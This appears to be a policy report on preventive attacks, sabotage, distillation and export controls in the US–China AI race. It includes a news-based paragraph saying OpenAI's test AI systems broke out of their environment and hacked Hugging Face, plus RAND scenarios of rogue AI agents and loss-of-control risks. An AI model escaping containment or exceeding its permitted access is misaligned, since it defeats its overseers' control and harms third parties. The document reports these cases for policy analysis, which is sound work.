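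In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear and military sites, and the United States then bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which it could have enriched to weapons grade for several bombs within weeks. Making a usable weapon would have taken longer, and American intelligence agencies had assessed in March that Iran was not building one. An early American assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed the programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. After the strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was.

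Iran had been close to weapons-grade material for several years before 2025, so closeness alone does not explain the timing of the 2025 attack. Israel and Iran had attacked each other directly in 2024, and Israeli strikes that October had weakened Iran's air defences, which made an attack easier. The United States and Israel attacked again in 2026. The countries had already fought a war by then, so the renewed fighting cannot count as a separate reaction to nuclear progress. It does fit Debs and Monteiro's 2013 prediction that a limited strike was highly unlikely to end the Iranian programme, which might even intensify afterwards.

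### How far the analogy reaches

The commitment problem could be more severe for AI than it was for the bomb. A nuclear weapon mainly protects its owner from attack, whereas some strategists think advanced AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others for a long time. Nothing would hold that state to a promise to use its power gently. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think that states might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining such a lead, especially if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. They also give reasons for doubt: policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not stop a project, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently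 harmless computing.

The nuclear record supports that last doubt. The only attack on a nuclear-armed state's programme in Fuhrmann's survey is Iraq's 1991 missile attack on Israel's Dimona site, which took place during a war and missed. Governments considered several others. Some strategists already propose covert sabotage for AI, and China or the United States might choose it over bombing.

AI projects are also harder to destroy than Osirak was. A company can keep copies of a trained model in several places, and bombing a data centre would destroy computing power but not the research ideas. An attack could still cause a long delay if the target had few other chips.

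A fast takeoff may avoid a preventive attack because governments can take years to act. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor about seven years after it began close monitoring, and struck Syria's reactor two years after the United States discovered it. At that pace, an 18-month takeoff could be over before a government attacked. But governments already watch AI closely, so they would not start from nothing, and Powell's argument implies that sudden shifts in power are the hardest to settle peacefully.

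Negotiation has the same timing problem. In a later paper, Bas and Coe find that deals to stop a nuclear programme are most likely when it is rudimentary or seems nearly finished. Late deals have to be more generous, and a state that expects one will refuse an early deal. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, the capability index goes from its halfway point to its end in about three months, so a state that held out for a late deal might have only weeks to conclude one.

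## Sabotage of a rival's AI project

The Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's centrifuges without starting a war, so covert sabotage may be a better guide to attacks on AI than the bombing of a reactor. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence on the possibility of such sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They called the theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

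### Why a bid for dominance should provoke sabotage

A state might race to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, in the hope of a monopoly on power. Losing control of the AI would endanger everyone, and keeping control would let the state impose its will on its rivals. Either outcome threatens the rivals' survival, so they have reason to disable the project before it succeeds, and one determined rival is enough to do so. A government that understands this will expect its project to be disabled and won't attempt the race.

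*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement, as the most dangerous part of the race. Its example is an AI that does research at 100 times human pace and is copied 10,000 times. Even if the overall speedup were only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year. The paper argues that a state running such a process at full speed would very probably lose control of it, and that officials might still accept a risk of 10% or more if falling behind seemed worse. The physicist Arthur Compton, by comparison, would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

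Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible responses. It rises from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres to wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. They expect missiles would probably be unnecessary, since covert attacks can do severe damage and leave few visible signs.

They think defence would be much harder. A state could bury its data centres, but construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal insiders would still be a threat, and rivals could sabotage the site during the years of construction.

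Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI superpowers are already in this standoff, but that it needs maintenance. They want each side to understand the steps on the other's escalation ladder, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the opening of a war. They also want states to put large data centres far from cities, keep AI chips away from extremists, and agree not to fortify their AI projects, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles. Even a rumour of fortification could look like a bid for monopoly. Inspections would let rivals distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs consumer services. The standoff would postpone superintelligence while governments worked out how to verify one another's restraint, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend it to last for decades.

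### Estimates of the risk

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, an American research institute, think war is much less likely. Their 2025 paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, assumes that rapid progress towards AGI continues and considers three ways this could lead to preventive war. They judge the probability low in absolute terms, and find that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A plausible reason is that a state with AGI could expect to win with modest losses, while a state that lagged behind would be attacking a stronger opponent.

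A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, finds that the risk of attack depends heavily on what leaders believe. An attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last.

Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, comes out somewhere in between. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the theory into three claims, taking the United States as the leader and China as the potential attacker for simplicity:

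| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the claims' probabilities gives about 25%, which is Delaney's estimate for the whole theory. The chance of a serious shock is higher, because the first two claims alone imply a 42% chance of attacks that delay American AI by six months or more. The difference of 17 percentage points is the chance that the attacks work and the United States does not back down, the outcome with the greatest danger of a larger war. These figures are one analyst's judgements, and the claims influence one another. China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation, and the United States may not race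 openly if it expects an attack.

### What leaders believe

A state has less reason to attack a rival's AI project if its own nuclear weapons would still protect it after it fell behind in AI. In the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that they would, because disarming a nuclear power would take an extremely complex operation that the attacker could never test in realistic conditions. The defender could also use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep their control systems off any network. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear power.

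Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that governments act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. Even if a disarming first strike is impossible, a leader who thinks a rival will soon be capable of one could still attack. This makes the hazard harder to forecast from capability alone, because it could stay near zero through years of rapid progress and then jump after one alarming intelligence briefing.

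Some evidence on this point comes from exercises such as RAND's "Day After AGI" series, which simulates a meeting of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president. Someone playing the national security adviser leads a discussion of an acute crisis that is also a sign of where AI is heading. The participants assess what it means for American security, discuss possible responses and recommend one.

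Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report on six runs of one such crisis. Players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a major advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe four runs in which rogue AI agents carried out a global cyberattack, and the players' response depended on whom they blamed. This is worrying for MAIM, because a government could retaliate against a rival for something that an AI did on its own. In "Cyber Surprise", another scenario in the series, participants playing American officials considered disrupting a rival's model.

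*Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, seems to point the other way. In its 2023 crisis games, the organisers randomly varied the AI capability of the players' rival, and this had no observable effect on the strategies that players chose. Random assignment makes this a better test of cause and effect than the RAND exercises, in which bolder players may have been more willing to believe in a first-mover advantage. But the two results are compatible. A rival's better AI may not alarm people unless they also think that it will decide who dominates the world, and few officials thought so in 2023. Both results also come from games, in which players did not risk losing a real war.

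### Seeing the threat in time

A government can only stop a project that it knows about and understands. Delaney expects China to follow American AI closely, since spying on rivals is in its interest and American companies probably can't keep its spies out. But a government can know what a lab has built without understanding how the technology will affect the balance of power. Many influential people in China doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might be working on other designs when the United States succeeds.

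If the takeoff is too fast, China may not notice in time to sabotage a US project, and if it is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive lead, so China would have nothing to prevent. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would give China both a motive and enough time to react. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts, from 9 to 18 months, fall in that range.

Even a well-informed government would find it hard to decide when to act, because AI capability grows gradually, whereas a nuclear strike is a discrete event. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) divides the AGI race into four phases but warns that they may not be distinct or observable. Hendrycks and colleagues treat recursion as the dangerous moment, but AI already does part of the research at leading labs, and its share could rise gradually until humans contribute nothing. Delaney describes how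 a state could exploit this by adding chips and enlarging its training runs a little at a time, so that no single step would justify an attack.

Delaney collects arguments for both sides, drawing on a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja. Defenders of MAIM can answer that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. Nobody has specified what a Russian aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, yet Russia would probably fly more aggressively if it knew that nobody would ever fire. They can add that an attacker can show its limits by starting with minor sabotage and leaving time to negotiate. This second answer is less convincing for a short takeoff, because the last three months of Gan's 18-month example would leave little time for one side to send a signal and the other to interpret it correctly.

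### Whether sabotage would stop a project

RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised the MAIM proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Michael Mazarr returned to their objections in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack came could also prevent it.

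Defenders reply that computing power is still very centralised and therefore fairly easy to disrupt. Sabotage could also make a government distrust its own AI. If a rival had tampered with a model, or merely claimed to have, the military might not dare to rely on it.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much damage an attacker would need to do. Suppose an attack destroys part of a lab's chips, and the lab's compute then resumes doubling every six months from the lower level. The 18-month takeoff would lengthen as follows.

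| Share of compute destroyed | Delay if attacked at the start | Delay if attacked in month 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1 months | 1.1 months |
| 75% | 8.6 months | 2.6 months |
| 90% | 15.1 months | 5.1 months |

To cause the six-month delay in Delaney's definition, an attacker would have to destroy about 63% of the lab's compute at the start, or 92% in month 15. If the lab could obtain no new chips afterwards, losing 90% in month 15 would delay it by about seven months. An attack is therefore most effective early, when a rival has the least reason to launch one. The model leaves out damage to the lab's AI systems and the time that staff would lose to repairs and investigations. It also covers only one lab, and an attacker who stopped one American company would leave its competitors running.

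A similar pattern appeared in Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which players explore possible futures for AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), drawing on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years, report that disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development without stopping it and made relations between the players less stable. A game's rules shape its results, so this is weaker evidence than a real case would be.

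### Deterrence or a hair trigger

Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction, which kept the Cold War from becoming a direct war. Neither side could gain by striking first, because the other would always have enough weapons left to retaliate. Under MAIM, both sides must be ready to strike first, on ambiguous evidence, at projects they can't observe well. They would watch each other with near-paranoia, and a misreading could start a war.

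*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but the game leads them to sabotage each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it.

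The legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael Kelly (2026) are more hopeful. They argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Both results can be right, because the answer depends on how much each government thinks it would lose if the race ended badly. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race self-defeating in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that anyone who believes the usual case for racing should think the loss would be very large. That case assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If so, China would have strong reasons to fight before it lost, and the United States would also risk losing control of the AI and losing its own liberal democracy.

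Mazarr doubts that either government will face such a moment. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, and to take years to produce practical advantages in areas such as biology. He thinks leaders in both countries have so far seen the competition as gradual. The AI Futures Project's forecasts challenge this argument more than any other part of the essay, because many small steps could still fit into a year.

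### Restraint and resilience

Mueller groups other ways to make a preventive attack less likely into three kinds: making the attack fail, threatening to punish it, and offering rewards that make peace more attractive. Threats of punishment work poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Hendrycks and Khoja had ruled out such trust, writing that states cannot rely on rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest accept that it is hard to build, for two reasons. A promise that requires enough sacrifice to be believable today may look trivial next to the gains from breaking it once the country is overwhelmingly powerful. Governments also change, so different leaders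 may have to keep the promise, and power may change their aims.

They nevertheless think partial reassurance could be enough, as the preventive-war example with a benefit worth 10 shows. The stronger state expected 6 from fighting at once, while the rising state could credibly leave it only 4 from the next year on. If the rising state could commit to leaving it about 5.6, peace would be worth as much to the stronger state as war. Doubt about the technology has a similar effect. If the stronger state could still count on 6 whenever the new weapon failed, it would prefer to wait as long as it thought the weapon had no more than about a 22% chance of working. Real adversaries are also uncertain whether AI can bring a decisive advantage, whether the United States will gain that advantage and whether it would abuse it.

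Patell and Guest consider measures including diplomacy, limits on who in government can use the most powerful systems, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave. They also discuss ways to make an attack on other countries difficult or impossible. These would address the commitment problem more directly, but several depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. American companies' independence from the government may not reassure other countries, because Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo as an extension of American state power.

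A rival can also misread signals of restraint. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door simulation of a crisis between the United States and China in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. The two governments at least have a channel for discussing the problem. AI was on the agenda when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, and *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) discusses what they could do next to build confidence.

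Mazarr proposes that the United States and China each formally promise not to attack the other's AI development, and that the United States disperse, conceal and defend its own so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes making the American AI ecosystem resilient without trying to win the race or slowing it down.

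Dispersing and hardening AI projects is almost the opposite of what MAIM requires. Hendrycks and colleagues want projects to remain exposed, because vulnerability discourages a bid for monopoly. Delaney even suggests that supporters of MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity at AI labs, so that rivals can see what the labs are doing and stop it by hacking rather than bombing. Dispersal and hardening protect a project once they are finished, but a rival that sees them begin may decide to attack while it still can, so they are safer to start early in a takeoff than late.

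### The hazard over a takeoff

If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, the risk of sabotage depends mostly on how close one state is to an AI monopoly. It stays low while the powers are level and rises steeply when one of them approaches a recursion. Successful deterrence would slow AI progress without any attacks, so a forecaster who only counted shocks would miss its effect.

Mazarr's view implies that the risk of an attack is low and has no sharp peak, unless governments adopt MAIM. If they did, each month of a tense standoff would carry some risk that a false alarm triggers an attack, even if AI made no progress. At an invented rate of 0.5% a month, the chance of at least one attack over five years would be 26%, so a longer standoff would not necessarily be safer.

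Burdette and Demelash argue that the most dangerous period may begin when one state has AGI and its rivals are about to catch up. The leader would then have a reason to strike, so the risk could stay high at the end of the takeoff instead of falling once the leader became too strong to attack. A close race would shorten this dangerous period.

Delaney's argument about speed implies that the hazard would first rise with the pace of AI and then fall as rivals ran out of time to respond, which a constant speed exponent can't capture. The 42% chance of a serious attack corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 0.54. Spread evenly over 18 months, that is 3% a month, and a six-month pause would raise the total chance to about 52%. If the whole hazard fell in the last three months, it would be 18% a month, and a six-month pause at that point would raise the total chance to about 80%. These figures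 assume that a pause doesn't make the rival less likely to attack. If the rival could verify that progress had stopped, it might no longer have a reason to attack, but a pause it couldn't verify would look much like a project that had gone into hiding.

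## Recorded attacks on AI laboratories and data centres

Hostile states and criminals have so far mostly tried to steal or copy the work of AI companies. There is no well-known case of a state sabotaging a rival's AI project, the kind of attack MAIM predicts, though successful covert sabotage could pass for an ordinary technical failure. Iran struck commercial data centres in 2026, during a war that did not begin over AI.

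### Thefts and intrusions

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its AI designs from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times story. OpenAI told its employees about the breach that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. Fortune (2024) reported no suspected link to a foreign government, but the breach led Leopold Aschenbrenner, a manager at OpenAI, to warn the board that the company was doing too little to protect its secrets from hostile states. The breach came within months of ChatGPT's release, which may have made OpenAI a more attractive target, but the hacker's motive is unknown. There is no sign that the theft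 slowed OpenAI down.

Employees can take secrets too. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with companies in China. Prosecutors said Ding began copying files in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, so the recent surge in AI capability cannot explain why the theft began.

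O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, reported that AI systems OpenAI was testing had broken out of their test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. No hostile state or criminal was behind the intrusion, which happened in July 2026. The AI's abilities led to the attack directly, without anyone having to see them, feel threatened and decide to act. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing might have blamed the American government, a risk that also appears in RAND's scenario with rogue AI agents.

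AI progress can also make attacks easier for people who already want to carry them out. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a lone activist, several criminals and a state espionage operator who each used AI to attack many victims, including Ukrainian government bodies, drone manufacturers and an airline. A year earlier, such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators. Anthropic's investigators no longer treat an attack's sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind it, which further weakens threats of punishment.

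### Copying models through their outputs

A company can copy much of a model's ability without breaking into its developer's systems. In distillation, it trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American companies object to rivals covertly distilling their models on a huge scale through fraudulent accounts.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American AI models since at least late 2024. The alleged targets include versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker charge than ordering them.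 At least one detail cannot be right, because the advisory lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025.

Anthropic has published the most figures. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it told two senators that people linked to Alibaba had conducted another 28.8 million between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September it had accused seven Chinese companies of further campaigns and given minimum totals for five of them.

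| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Together these come to about 190 million exchanges, roughly 12 times the February total.

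OpenAI reported a smaller campaign. It noticed low-level activity on 1 July 2026, counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and stopped the operation on 28 July, by which time there were 15,000 suspicious users. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the activity but published no evidence, citing security reasons. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* states that the operators did not compromise a database or get direct access to stored conversations.

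China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as common practice, including among American companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It also threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese AI companies. Distillation could therefore provoke a trade conflict even if it doesn't directly harm the lab whose model is copied. Anthropic has already cited it as a reason to keep restricting chip exports to China, because copying on this scale also requires advanced chips.

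### Faster rivals

Copying a model mainly speeds up the copier, unlike bombing a data centre, which slows its owner. The American agencies say that distillation significantly shortens development and lowers the cost of training a frontier model. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3, from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking ability. Anthropic does not offer Mythos to the general public. Anthropic also said that Zhipu had tried to copy the hacking skills of leading American models before it released GLM-5.3.

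It is harder to establish how much copying helps. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, compares the best American and Chinese models on an index of more than 50 benchmarks. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. A later comparison puts Claude Fable 5 five points ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which the American agencies say Moonshot trained partly on Fable 5's answers.

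The timing does not fit the simple explanation that copying closed the gap. The agencies date the earliest known campaign to late 2024, shortly before the gap reached its low point, and the gap then widened while the alleged copying continued. It might have widened further without the copying, and earlier campaigns may have escaped notice. SCSP recognises real Chinese engineering gains and warns that benchmark results cannot separate them from the effects of distillation.

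A government whose companies can copy a rival's abilities within months may have less reason to bomb that rival's data centres. But effective copying would also shrink the leading state's advantage and bring closer the moment that Burdette and Demelash consider most dangerous, when rivals are about to catch up.

Defending against copying also burdens the victim. Anthropic now shows users only a summary of Claude's reasoning and can require users it finds suspicious to prove their identity. Neither measure is likely to slow its research much, but cheap imitations could reduce the revenue that pays for later models.

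### Iranian strikes in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, after the United States and Israel had launched a major assault on Iran, Iranian drones hit data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. They struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly and damaged a third, in Bahrain, when a drone landed nearby (Fortune, 2026). The attack disrupted about 60 AWS services (The Record, *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*), and Kahn (2026) described outages in banking and payments. The Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, called it the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

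The damage lasted much longer than the first outages. In September, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Most customers had already moved to other regions. AWS gave no date for recovery, and the UAE was considering underground data centres (Tom's Hardware, *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*).

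Advances in AI did not start this war, but AI had some part in Iran's choice of targets. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it attacked Amazon for supporting the American military, which uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Claude. AWS also runs much ordinary commercial computing, and a country fighting the United States might have attacked it even if it ran no AI.

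In April a Revolutionary Guard officer threatened the "complete and utter annihilation" of OpenAI's $30 billion Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi if the United States carried out its threats against Iranian civilian infrastructure, according to TNW's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Days earlier the Guard had listed 18 American technology companies as legitimate military targets. eWeek's *Iran Threatens 'Annihilation' of OpenAI’s $30B Stargate Data Center in Abu Dhabi* gives the site's planned size as 500,000 Nvidia chips. A ceasefire was in place by 9 April, when Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) argued that such sites remained active targets. The threat depended on whether the United States attacked power plants and bridges, not on anything OpenAI had built or might build, so the campus was a valuable target in a dispute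 over something else.

The strikes probably had little effect on the pace of AI. Amazon still planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, and the lost sites were a small part of its worldwide network. In Gan's model, a lab that lost 5% of its compute at the start of an 18-month takeoff would finish about nine days late. Six months of repairs would matter more if an attack hit a site with a large share of one lab's chips, because that is a third of such a takeoff.

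AI progress can therefore make a war more disruptive to AI without making the war more likely. If companies build more AI data centres in the Gulf, the chance that a war there interrupts AI development rises even if the chance of war stays the same. That part of the hazard would be endogenous, because AI progress is the reason for much of the building.

### More attacks or more to attack

As companies build more data centres, the number of attacks will rise even if the risk to each one stays constant. Amazon, for example, opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022, so a war in 2018 could not have damaged either. A rise in reported attacks therefore does not show by itself that each lab or data centre faces more danger.

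The right denominator for an attack rate depends on the question. An insurer estimating the risk to each building would divide the number of attacks by the number of data centres. A forecaster estimating the chance that at least one attack will noticeably slow AI should not adjust for growth in data centres that AI progress itself caused. But as the network grows, each attack destroys a smaller share of its computing power, so attacks can become more common while serious delays do not.

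For distillation, detection is the bigger problem. Suppose companies noticed 20% of 10 campaigns one year and 80% of 15 the next. The reported number would rise sixfold, from 2 to 12, although the real number rose by half. Anthropic did strengthen its detection systems in 2026. The June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, and the average number of exchanges per day is about two and a half times as high in the September figures. Alibaba may have copied more over the summer, or Anthropic may have traced more of the traffic back to it.

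Companies have also become more willing to disclose incidents. OpenAI kept its 2023 breach from the public for over a year, but in 2026 it announced the July campaign within about two months. Labs have commercial and political reasons to publicise Chinese copying, so the number of announcements is a poor measure of the hazard, even if the accusations are true.

Anthropic was already watching a MiniMax campaign when it released a new Claude model, and within 24 hours MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model. Better detection or a larger number of labs cannot explain such a sudden change within a single campaign. This is good evidence that copiers respond to new capabilities, and that they do so within a day, whereas governments took years to respond to nuclear programmes. However, MiniMax moved its existing traffic, and Anthropic did not report that the total rose.

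Distilling a model also requires access to it. By September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the general public could not use. Zhipu failed to get what it wanted from the better-protected Fable, so it switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards it judged to be weaker. The risk of copying therefore depends on which capabilities outsiders can access, and may be lowest for a lab's most advanced model. Keeping a model private would not protect it from hackers or disloyal employees, and would give a determined rival more reason to use them.

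## Chip controls and mineral export restrictions, 2022 to 2026

An export control requires companies to get a government licence before selling certain goods or technologies abroad. If the government refuses licences, the control amounts to a ban. The United States and China have used such controls against each other's chip and AI industries since 2022. Both governments announce their controls publicly, so the timing and stated reasons are much easier to check than those of a covert attack. The table lists the main moves, with the time since the previous move by either side and the most likely immediate trigger for each.

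| Date | Move | Time since last move | Most likely trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Oct 2022 | US restricts AI chips and chipmaking equipment | – | Fear of Chinese military AI |
| 3 Jul 2023 | China requires licences for gallium and germanium | 9 months | Western chip controls |
| 17 Oct 2023 | US restricts chips redesigned to fit the 2022 limits | 3.5 months | Workarounds |
| 20 Oct 2023 | China requires licences for graphite | 3 days | Latest US rule |
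| 15 Aug 2024 | China requires licences for antimony | 10 months | Unclear |
| 2 Dec 2024 | US restricts memory for AI chips and more equipment | 3.5 months | Workarounds |
| 3 Dec 2024 | China bans sales of three metals to the US | 1 day | Latest US rule |
| 13 Jan 2025 | US announces the AI Diffusion Rule | 6 weeks | AI progress |
| 4 Feb 2025 | China requires licences for tungsten and four other metals | 3 weeks | Tariffs |
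| 4 Apr 2025 | China requires licences for seven rare earths | 2 months | Tariffs |
| 9 Apr 2025 | US requires licences for Nvidia's H20 chip | 5 days | AI progress, in part |
| 29 Sep 2025 | US extends its blacklist to subsidiaries | 6 months | Workarounds |
| 9 Oct 2025 | China extends its rare-earth controls worldwide | 10 days | Latest US rule |
| 10 Nov 2025 | Truce takes effect | 1 month | Harm to both sides |
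| 15 Jan 2026 | US eases some chip sales to China | 2 months | Truce and lobbying |
| 16 Oct 2026 | China drafts controls on 23 AI technologies | 9 months | AI progress |
| 19 Nov 2026 | US restricts remote access to chips | 1 month | Workarounds |

The triggers are judgements, and several moves had more than one. "Workarounds" means that companies had found ways around an earlier control.

### The first exchanges

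The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued the first rules in October 2022. They covered advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts and equipment for making advanced chips. The stated aim was to stop China using them for weapons, military planning and surveillance. ChatGPT came out almost eight weeks later, so it cannot have prompted the rules. American officials were acting on what they expected AI to become. Three weeks before the rules were issued, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had argued that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

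Citing national security, China announced that it would require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in radar, fibre optics and some chips. It produces most of the world's supply of both. The Dutch government had published limits on exports of chipmaking machines three days earlier, after months of American pressure.

Nvidia had designed versions of its AI chips, such as the H800, that stayed within the 2022 limits. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted those chips too, and within days China announced licence requirements for graphite exports. In December 2024 BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) restricted high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI chips fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. The next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and accused Washington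 of stretching the idea of national security and using trade as a weapon.

The American control most directly concerned with AI progress, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), came in the last days of the Biden administration. Known as the AI Diffusion Rule, it covered advanced chips across most of the world and the weights of the most capable closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are enough to run it. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

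### Tariffs and rare earths

China's first two moves of 2025 responded to tariffs. It announced the February controls the day a new 10% American tariff took effect. On 2 April President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, and two days later China required licences for seven rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets inside motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. China processes about 90% of the world's supply. Some carmakers ran short within weeks, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for about a week.

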